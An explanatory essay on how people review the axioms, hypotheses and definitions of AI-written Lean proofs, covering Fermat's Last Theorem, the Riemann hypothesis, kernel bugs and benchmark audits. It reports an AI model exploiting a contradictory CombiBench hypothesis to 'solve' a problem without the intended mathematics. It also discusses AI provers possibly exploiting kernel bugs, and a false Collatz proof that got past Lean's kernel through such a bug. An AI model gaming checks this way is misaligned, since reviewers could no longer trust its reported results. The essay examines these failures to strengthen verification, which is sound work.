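# Human review of assumptions in AI-assisted proof

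## What a machine-checked proof takes for granted

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and lately AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. The idea is about a century old. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) restates David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A computer can check such a sequence without understanding it.

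The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formal proofs used to take years of human labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. AI systems now translate informal mathematics into Lean themselves, a process called autoformalization. In August 2026, one of them wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

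### From claim to announcement

Those 13 million lines prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The informal claim is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, on paper. To get a version that Lean could check, somebody first had to put the claim into Lean's language. A project at Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* page has a formal statement of this kind, which in slightly shortened form looks like this:

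```
theorem flt (x y z : ℕ+) (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ+ stands for the positive integers and ℕ for the natural numbers. The label `hn` names the condition that n is greater than 2, and everything after the last colon is the conclusion.

The prover in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* was a group of Claude agents. According to the paper, a team at the AI company Anthropic wrote a one-line goal statement and no other Lean. The agents wrote the rest, working in parallel and checking one another's intermediate statements. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, and nobody has refereed the code as mathematics.

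The proof then went to the kernel, the small program inside a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. Whatever produces a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks the result. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), gives this design as the reason Lean suits AI-written mathematics. Lean's kernel accepted the Fermat proof, as did a second kernel written by other programmers in another language. A tool named comparator confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference file.

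The announcement came last, on September 4. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the Imperial College project, says the proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

Not every announcement matches its Lean code so closely. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard estimates that in around 38 of those with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

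### What the kernel certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies one thing, which logicians write as

A, H ⊢ C

and read as "from axioms A and hypotheses H, conclusion C follows". An axiom is a statement that every proof in the system may use without proving it. A hypothesis is a condition written into one particular theorem, such as n > 2 above, and the theorem applies only where the condition holds. Definitions run through all three letters. They are the formal text that fixes what a word or symbol means, down to what counts as a number or a power. Axioms, hypotheses and definitions together are the assumptions of the result.

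The certificate does not establish that A and H are true, or that C, with its definitions unpacked, is the intended claim. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists typical ways a formal statement can differ from the intended claim: a missing hypothesis, a wrong encoding of an object, or a conclusion that is too weak. A test problem with any of these faults can mislead even if it passes every mechanical check.

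The certificate also does not cover any prose proof printed alongside the code. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to write in Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a correct proof that used the right factors, and Lean accepted it. They also found mismatches between the prose and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives and the closest Lean version needs five. They do not say OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they argue that a referee still needs to check the written argument after the theorem has been machine-checked.

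All this assumes that the kernel works, and kernels have had bugs. de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. In response, Lean now ships with four additional kernels, so a user can run the same proof through all of them. One of the four comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, which itself assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. With these extra kernels, a bug would have to be in several independently written programs at once to let a false proof through. They don't protect against a bad assumption, though, because they all start from the same A and H.

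### Axioms, and what follows from a contradiction

Most Lean mathematics rests on three standard axioms. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation*, a textbook chapter, explains them:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related things as one thing, for instance all whole numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7.
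- `Classical.choice` produces an object from a proof that some such object exists.

Together, Lean's three standard axioms imply that every proposition is either true or false. Mathematicians regard these axioms as harmless, and Mathlib depends on them.

Anyone can add a fourth axiom to Lean's standard three. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual warns that this is risky because Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the old ones. If the axioms prove both a statement and its negation, they can be used to prove any statement.

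1. P holds.
2. So "P or Q" holds, because an "or" needs only one true side.
3. But not-P holds as well, which rules out the first side.
4. So Q holds.

Those four lines work for any Q. The manual's example adds a false axiom and proves 2 = 5 in one more line, and the kernel accepts the proof.

An axiom can look sensible and still contradict Lean's standard axioms. The manual gives the example of a principle about functions that work on lists of any type: transforming the entries before applying the function gives the same result as transforming them afterwards. This principle is useful in some programming languages, and it looks plausible because such a function seems unable to inspect the entries, so it could only rearrange, drop or repeat them. But classical reasoning permits a function that breaks the principle by returning the empty list when the entries are natural numbers and leaving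 every other list unchanged.

Axioms can at least be traced. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, even indirectly. It also reports `sorryAx`, the placeholder Lean inserts where a proof is unfinished.

### Hypotheses and vacuous theorems

A false assumption can also be a hypothesis of a single theorem, where Lean's list of axioms does not reveal it. On a Lean forum, Rute and Pechersky (2022) discussed a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4. The proof is short because the hypothesis contradicts arithmetic, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean lists no axioms for this theorem.

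This theorem is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses can never all hold. It is true in the way that "every unicorn in this room weighs nine tonnes" is true, and it gives no information about 3 and 4.

Any reader would notice a hypothesis like 1 = 2, but contradictions in real cases are harder to spot. One olympiad problem in CombiBench, a collection of formal test problems, concerned an infinite word in two letters with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the formal version required that no smaller number be a period, and it counted 0 among the smaller numbers. Every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that an AI model derived the contradiction and used it to "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics. The benchmark's maintainers have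 since corrected the formal version.

Two hypotheses can also contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. One hypothesis was that a list of zeros was complete and another was that the list was in a certain order, but the two could not both hold. The statement had already passed an automated check of whether it was faithful to the original text.

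A hypothesis can also be satisfiable but unproved. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large project in quantum complexity theory in which the team turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis of its theorem. This is legitimate, provided the announcement mentions the condition. The team's automatic axiom audit could not detect it, so other checks and mathematical review had to catch such premises.

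Reviewers can also be too suspicious. One critic of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis found intermediate conditions in the code that were trivially true, and concluded that the whole theorem was void. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) confirmed most of what the critic had seen in the code but rejected the conclusion. A premise that can never hold makes a theorem empty, but one that always holds does not weaken it, since "if true, then P" is equivalent to P. The final theorem was also the plain Riemann hypothesis, with no such condition attached.

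### A wrong statement that nobody can prove, and one that anybody can

Definitions can spoil a result when the axioms are in order and there is no contradiction anywhere. Buzzard's post on the Xena blog has a two-line example. The first line announces a proposition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, and the second gives its content:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

That is, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ are both 0.

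The statement still compiles, because compiling only establishes that it is well formed. The Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* states, "Nonsensical statements are not propositions, but false statements are." No proof of the statement will compile, so long as the axioms are sound. Excluding zero fixes the statement. The Imperial College version does this by using ℕ+, and Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* does it by considering only nontrivial solutions.

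A mistake of this sort wastes time, but it comes to light when the AI prover fails or finds a counterexample and somebody goes back to check the statement. A statement that is true but differs from the intended one is worse, because the prover succeeds and nothing prompts anyone to look.

A hard statement and a trivial one can have almost the same name. Mathlib's file on Fermat's Last Theorem contains two definitions whose names differ by a single prime mark. The first rules out nonzero solutions in a given number system. The second is weaker because it allows solutions built from numbers that have reciprocals in that system. Over the whole numbers, the two are equivalent. Over the fractions, the first is as hard as Fermat's theorem, because multiplying out the denominators turns a fractional solution into a whole-number one, but the second is trivial, because every nonzero fraction has a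 reciprocal. Mathlib documents the difference, but a reader of a theorem that used the second definition would have to know to check for it.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a flawed Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, a famously hard problem. The conjecture says that every even number n from 4 up is the sum of two primes, p + q = n. Karazoupis replaced this equation with, in effect, p + q − n = 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for n = 20 and every other even number from 6 up, and the altered statement can be proved in about a line.

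Six kernel checks accepted the proof, with no added axioms and no unfinished steps. Karazoupis then tested the pair in ordinary integer arithmetic against 999,998 even targets, and it was wrong for every one except the number 6. The experiment shows that more kernels would not have helped, but because the error was planted, it doesn't show how often such errors happen by accident. Anyone who had tried the statement on the number 20 would have caught this one.

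The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and says that Lean can check only the first. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest procedure for them, which is to rebuild the proof in a sealed environment and check it with several kernels. The manual still lists human error in the trusted statement among the things that can go wrong after this procedure. It advises anyone in doubt to investigate the statement carefully, along with every definition it refers to.

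## Why people review the assumptions and leave the proof to the machine

Reading the statement carefully is practical only because statements are usually short. Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines of Lean to state, while the proof that Claude agents wrote is 13 million lines long. A proof can grow without limit as the problem gets harder or the writer more long-winded, but the length of the statement depends only on the question being asked. So the few people who can judge what a formal statement means read the statement, and computers check the proof.

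The idea of leaving proof checking to a machine is older than AI-written proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes a design principle in which a proof assistant stores every low-level step so that a separate program can check them all later. The stored proof may take up megabytes, but the checking program can stay small. This principle covers how a machine checks the proof, but not what a person should read.

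### Pollack's two questions

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), the computer scientist Robert Pollack imagined giving a reader some computer files and saying they contained a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no such files existed at the time). He asked how the files could give the reader a reason to believe the theorem, since they would be too long for anyone to read through and feel sure of having understood. Pollack split the problem into two questions.

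The question "Is it a theorem?" is about whether the files contain a derivation by the rules of the stated logic, and a machine can answer it. The difficulty is knowing whether to trust the machine's answer. Pollack's solution was a simple program that does no searching or guessing and only checks that each step follows by a rule. People can read such a program, and others can write independent ones.

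The question "What theorem is it?" is about whether the formal theorem means what its author says it means. Pollack argued that no machine can settle this, because the author's account of the meaning is informal. A person can settle it without reading the proof, but needs to read the outstanding assumptions, the formal statement, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly.

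Reviewers don't need to read the rest of the file. An intermediate lemma can be pointless, badly named or different from what its writer intended without doing harm, because the checker has verified that it follows from the axioms and that the final theorem follows from it. A mistake in the final statement has no such safeguard, because nothing later depends on that statement.

Pollack thought that working out what a theorem claims is no harder for a formal proof than for an ordinary paper. That depends on having a good library. Mathematicians don't redefine the natural numbers for each new theorem, and Pollack wanted shared collections of formal definitions that many people had checked and used. Mathlib is now such a collection for Lean.

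A formal statement can be long when the library lacks the definitions it needs. Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Checkers also haven't always been shorter than the proofs they check. Pollack relays J Moore's remark that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe everything the early prover NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, because the program was longer.

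### Five conditions

Getting from "the checker accepted this file" to "the announced result is true" takes five conditions:

1. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a conclusion that doesn't follow from the assumptions.
2. The list of assumptions is complete. Pollack noted that the reader has to trust the tool that prints this list, because the proof is too big to search by hand.
3. What people reviewed is what the machine proved. A reader sees characters on a screen, while the checker works on an internal data structure, and Pollack warned that a proof means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the two correspond. With AI-written proofs there is also a cruder danger, that the finished file contains a slightly different theorem from the one people read.
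4. The reviewer judges correctly that the assumptions are true and mean what the author intended.
5. Nobody claims more than the statement says. An announcement can go wrong here even if every line of the Lean code is right, as readers could have found with the 38 or so OpenAI papers whose code proves something other than the main theorem.

The argument fails if any one of the five fails. More computing power helps with the soundness of the checker, the completeness of the list and the match between the two texts. It helps much less with a reviewer's judgement, and not at all with the wording of a press release.

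### Whether the checker is sound

A checker can be unsound because its logic is inconsistent or because its programmers made a mistake. The logic is the smaller worry, because a contradiction in it would also be a contradiction in something close to the usual foundations of mathematics. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Werner shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets.

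In July 2026, a programming error let an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, get past Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the error within an hour of the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The standard protection is a second, independently written checker, but in the Collatz case it failed. An out-of-date copy of nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the kernel bug was discovered. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had ported that part of the code from the official kernel, so it was not an independent check on that part.

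Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the affair as a sign that second checkers aren't worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't start either.

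De Moura drew the opposite lesson two days later, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. He also had new evidence from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. Nanoda caught every one that turned up. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than a published false proof, so they aren't quite the case Paulson asked for, but they show that nanoda would have stopped several attacks that Lean's kernel would have let through.

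A checker with a proof of its own correctness gives stronger protection. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) why this became urgent. When AI models started finding kernel bugs, people wondered whether an AI prover might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but the number of newly found bugs did rise sharply. Under his supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, the kernel with a consistency proof that now ships with Lean.

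The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret all of it as true statements about sets. No model makes 1 = 2 true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of 1 = 2. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's code. The one remaining risk De Moura names, besides the assumption about set theory, is a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in the surrounding software would now have to affect two unrelated systems in the same way.

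This check is also partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, and con-leche is supposed to guard against errors in that kernel, among other things. Pollack anticipated this problem in 1997, noting that a proof that a checker works is too long to read, so believing it requires a checker that one already trusts. The circularity is less serious than it sounds, because a false theorem would get through only if the official kernel had missed an error in con-leche's proof and con-leche then went wrong on the very proof in question.

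Soundness is probably the best supported of the five conditions, though it can't be certain. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena. The main reservation is size. De Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that people are now proposing.

### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

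On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and no paper came with it. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

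The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is exactly one smooth way to extend it to every other complex number except s = 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that wherever ζ(s) = 0, apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is ½. This matters because the zeros govern the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

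Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, `RiemannHypothesis`, predates the proof. It is a single sentence of Lean, which a reviewer reads clause by clause.

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts attention to the zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means "there is no natural number n for which s is −2(n + 1)".
- `s ≠ 1` leaves out the number 1.
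- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half.

Even the last clause is worth checking, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which would make 1/2 equal to 0. Here the left-hand side is a real number, so Lean treats the right-hand side as real too, and the clause is fine.

The third clause excludes the zeros at the negative even numbers, which mathematicians call trivial. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same convention that caused the error in Buzzard's example of Fermat's Last Theorem, so n + 1 starts at 1 and the excluded values are −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without the clause the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

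The exclusion of s = 1 is odder, because the zeta function has no value there. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In Lean, however, it is inconvenient to work with functions that lack a value somewhere, so the usual practice is to fill the gap with an arbitrary one, known as a junk value. The best-known example is 1/0 = 0. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how the zeta function, which they built for Mathlib, acquired a junk value that nobody had chosen. They start from a function Λ₀, given by an integral that makes sense for every s, and then set

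Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. As s approaches 1, the term 1/(1 − s) should blow up. At s = 1 itself it becomes 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0, so the term vanishes and a perfectly ordinary number remains.

When David Loeffler first announced the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it was missing the condition s ≠ 1. Buzzard posted about it on Twitter, and he and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem in the discussion that followed. At that point nobody knew what number Lean assigned to ζ(1). If it had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the Lean statement would have been trivially false.

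Finding the value took what Loeffler and Stoll call a "lengthy and quite delicate computation". It is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, so the first version was harmless. *The Twenty Lines*, on the site Artificial Wasteland, has a Lean proof that the statements with and without s ≠ 1 are equivalent. But this was luck, and Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI prover might exploit such an oversight to "settle" a famous conjecture through an uninteresting corner case.

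The episode supports Pollack's division of labour. Specialists in number theory wrote that line and it compiled, but it still had a flaw that no kernel could have detected. Other people found the flaw by reading that one line closely, and nobody could read 17 million lines with the same attention.

### What else the twenty lines contain

Alpöge's release proves four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis in slightly different notation, and three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but have terms with a repeating pattern of coefficients. In total, a reviewer has to read 19 lines, including Mathlib's definition, or 24 with the list of axioms.

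The statements about L-functions were not in Mathlib beforehand, so they had not had years of readers. They have traps of their own. A simple L-function keeps only the odd terms of the zeta series:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s)

The factor 1 − 2⁻ˢ is zero whenever s = 2πik/log 2 for a whole number k, and all those points have real part 0. The formal statement says that zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1 have real part ½. If its author had written "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", that one wrong symbol would have made the statement false. Artificial Wasteland removes or changes each clause in this way to find out what the clause had excluded.

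Five days after the release, another Anthropic employee, Luke Sernau, published a shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. The file of statements is byte-for-byte identical to the original, though it now depends on a different version of Mathlib. The new version dropped almost all of the original proof, but a reviewer of the statements had no new text to read.

"About twenty lines" somewhat overstates the difference in size, because the name `riemannZeta` stands for a construction that rests on thousands of lines in Mathlib. These include about 900 on the theta function behind Λ₀ and 3,300 on extending functions like zeta beyond the region where their series converge. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports the number of declarations (single named items such as definitions or theorems) in the exported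 files. The file with the five statements and the library material they depend on has 51,692 declarations. The file with the proof has 1,468,418, or about 28 times as many, which is still a large difference but far less than a million to one.

Most of those 51,692 declarations need no fresh reading, partly because Mathlib's reviewers have already checked them and partly because other results in Mathlib give evidence that the definition is right. Loeffler and Stoll derived well-known facts from their definition, such as ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's formula for ζ as a product over the primes. A wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy both. Also, by a theorem of complex analysis, only one function can agree with the series and extend smoothly to the rest of the plane, so a reviewer who knows that the defined function has those two properties can skip the details of its construction. Reviewers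 of a library that an AI system wrote last month would have to check much more basic definitions, because the library has no such history of review.

### How the community checked it

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: does the Lean statement have the intended meaning, does the code compile, does it prove that same statement, and does Lean accept the proof only because of a kernel bug? The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof passed all four checks.

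The communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had already vetted Mathlib's definition, for assurance that the formal statement matched the informal one. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same exported proof file. To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. Because they worked from an inert export, any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

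Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks, which he ran with Claude Code. All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the proof because they didn't yet support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. He recorded that the older copies had not checked the proof, rather than that they had rejected it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same outcome from a separate run at the University of Waterloo that started from Alpöge's original archive.

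Together, these checks cover the first four conditions about as well as anyone has managed for a proof of this size. The fifth, about claiming too much, was a minor issue. News of the release spread under the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", which some mathematicians use for a statement about a much larger family of functions. Sutherland's page limits the name to Dirichlet L-functions. The communities' statement is narrower still, since it covers only the wording of the plain Riemann hypothesis and not that of the other theorems. Readers have to turn to explanations like Rubinstein's for those.

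### A proof that nobody understands

After this checking, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but had very little idea why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede see this as a reason to withhold the word "triumph". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible, that mathematicians should be able to share it, and that it should give them insight. They also argue that a traditional proof lets a reader believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, since the reader can in principle check every step alone. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a similar complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has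 verified, but regards his belief as basically an appeal to authority.

The objection about insight is correct, but it doesn't count against the safeguard. People recommend reviewing the assumptions only as a way to find out whether a claim is true. Pollack had already pointed out that explanation has no bearing on whether a formal proof is correct, though it may help a reader see what the theorem means.

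People can also work on understanding a proof later, as a separate task. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The Riemann proof was the least digested, and Tao expected digesting it to take some time. Rubinstein started almost at once, with AI help. By 22 November he had a 265-page draft that reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking claims. The draft does not prove any of them outright.

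The point about relying on someone's word is harder to answer. A partial answer is that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, which for con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and a few minutes. A determined reader can also study the checker's code, which is what Pollack meant by understanding the checker in place of the proof. In practice hardly anyone will do this, and most people will take the result on trust, as they do Wiles's proof. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians rely on one another for tools outside their own field, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

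A coincidence on the day of Alpöge's release shows how the two kinds of proof compare as evidence of truth. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. It was the sort of document De Toffoli and Duede want, and an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Torres recounts, several people had written to Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

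Still, leaving a proof unread makes a wrong statement harder to catch. A mathematician who follows an ordinary proof also tests the statement, because an argument that is too easy, or never uses one of the hypotheses, suggests that the theorem isn't the intended one. Nobody has read the 17 million lines of proof, and no paper accompanies them, so catching a bad statement depends entirely on the people who read the twenty lines.

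## The faults that assumptions contain

Experts read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for years. Most formal statements get far less attention, and many contain mistakes. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, collections of formal problems that AI developers use to test their provers. A benchmark usually states each problem both in words and in Lean, so an auditor can compare the two.

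*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audits five such collections. MiniF2F has 488 olympiad-level problems, ProofNet has 371 undergraduate exercises, and FormalMath has 5,560 problems ranging from olympiad to undergraduate level. CombiBench has 100 problems in combinatorics, and ProverBench has 325, mostly from textbooks and tutorials. Developers have copied, ported and corrected these collections many times, so the audit covers 13 variants, with 10,318 statements in all.

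### What the 4,833 findings count

The auditors ran small programs, called static checkers, on every statement. Most of these look for a risky expression and then try to prove that it is safe. When a statement contains a − b for natural numbers, for instance, the checker tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and reports the expression if the attempt fails. Other checkers try to prove that a statement is faulty. One searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

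The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 (399 in one place in the paper's text) have mechanical certification, such as a counterexample or a contradiction.

Dividing either number by 10,318 would not give an error rate. The variants overlap heavily. Seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F, and two of those seven contain the same statements packaged differently, so their 74 findings are counted twice. One statement can also trigger several checkers. And most findings are only warnings, because the condition that makes an expression safe may be outside the part the checker examines. When the auditors labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand, 13 were false alarms.

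The certified findings are also unevenly distributed. Exactly half of them, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench. FormalMath's full release has 141, or about one for every 39 statements. That may be an undercount, since the static checkers don't use the original wording of each problem and so can't detect when the Lean version omits part of it.

The audit sorts faults by where they enter, because that determines how to repair them. Some arise in the translation from words to Lean. Others arise when the testing software accepts something that isn't a proof. Before Lean 4.20, for example, a bug let the search command `apply?` report success for theorems that the kernel had never checked, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Others appear later, as Lean and Mathlib change. Someone reviewing one theorem is mostly looking for translation faults, and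 will find it more useful to sort those by their effect on the theorem.

### Too easy

A theorem becomes too easy when its conclusion loses something. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns a triangle with sides a, b and c. It asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

and then asks when equality occurs. A widely used miniF2F version has these parts:

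- `0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c` makes the three lengths positive.
- `c < a + b` and two similar lines ensure that the lengths form a triangle.
- The conclusion is the inequality.

Every line is correct, but the Lean omits the question about equality. A version from the company Harmonic restores it by adding that the expression is 0 exactly when a = b and b = c. Half of that addition is trivial, because all three brackets are 0 in an equilateral triangle. The harder half is showing that no other triangle gives 0, which a prover given the shorter version never has to do. A reviewer who reads only the Lean won't notice the omission. To catch it, the reviewer has to start from the problem in words and check that the Lean includes each thing the problem asks for.

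A formal statement can also omit conditions from its conclusion. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A group is a set with an operation that behaves like the composition of symmetries. A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p, and normality is a property that most subgroups lack.) The Lean version omits both conditions on p and accepts any natural number. So p = 1 works, because the subgroup then has a single element, and a one-element subgroup is always normal.

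Restoring only one of the two conditions wouldn't be enough. With "prime" alone, p = 5 also gives a one-element subgroup, and with "divides 312" alone, p = 1 is still allowed. Both conditions describe something that the theorem claims to exist, so leaving them out weakens the conclusion, even though they look like hypotheses.

Sometimes the formal version of a problem leaves less for the solver to do than the original. One miniF2F problem defines a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ and requires a proof that 2 * 6 = 100. Harmonic's version states only that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, so the definition has already been applied. Another olympiad problem defines a function f by three rules and requires the value of f(4, 1981), which is extremely large. The formal version requires only a rule for getting from each value f(4, y) to the next. That rule is a necessary step, but the solver would still have to find a starting value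 and apply the rule 1,981 times. This also happens with research problems. An AI system settled a version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than the problem's author had intended.

### False

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem harder to prove, because the theorem has to cover more cases. If any of the extra cases is a counterexample, the theorem is false. The audit, however, describes omissions in general as making a problem easier.

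CombiBench has a problem about 997 points in a plane. The midpoint of the line segment joining each pair of points is coloured red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. That version also joined each point to itself, which adds red points and makes the target easier to reach. The maintainers have since corrected both mistakes.

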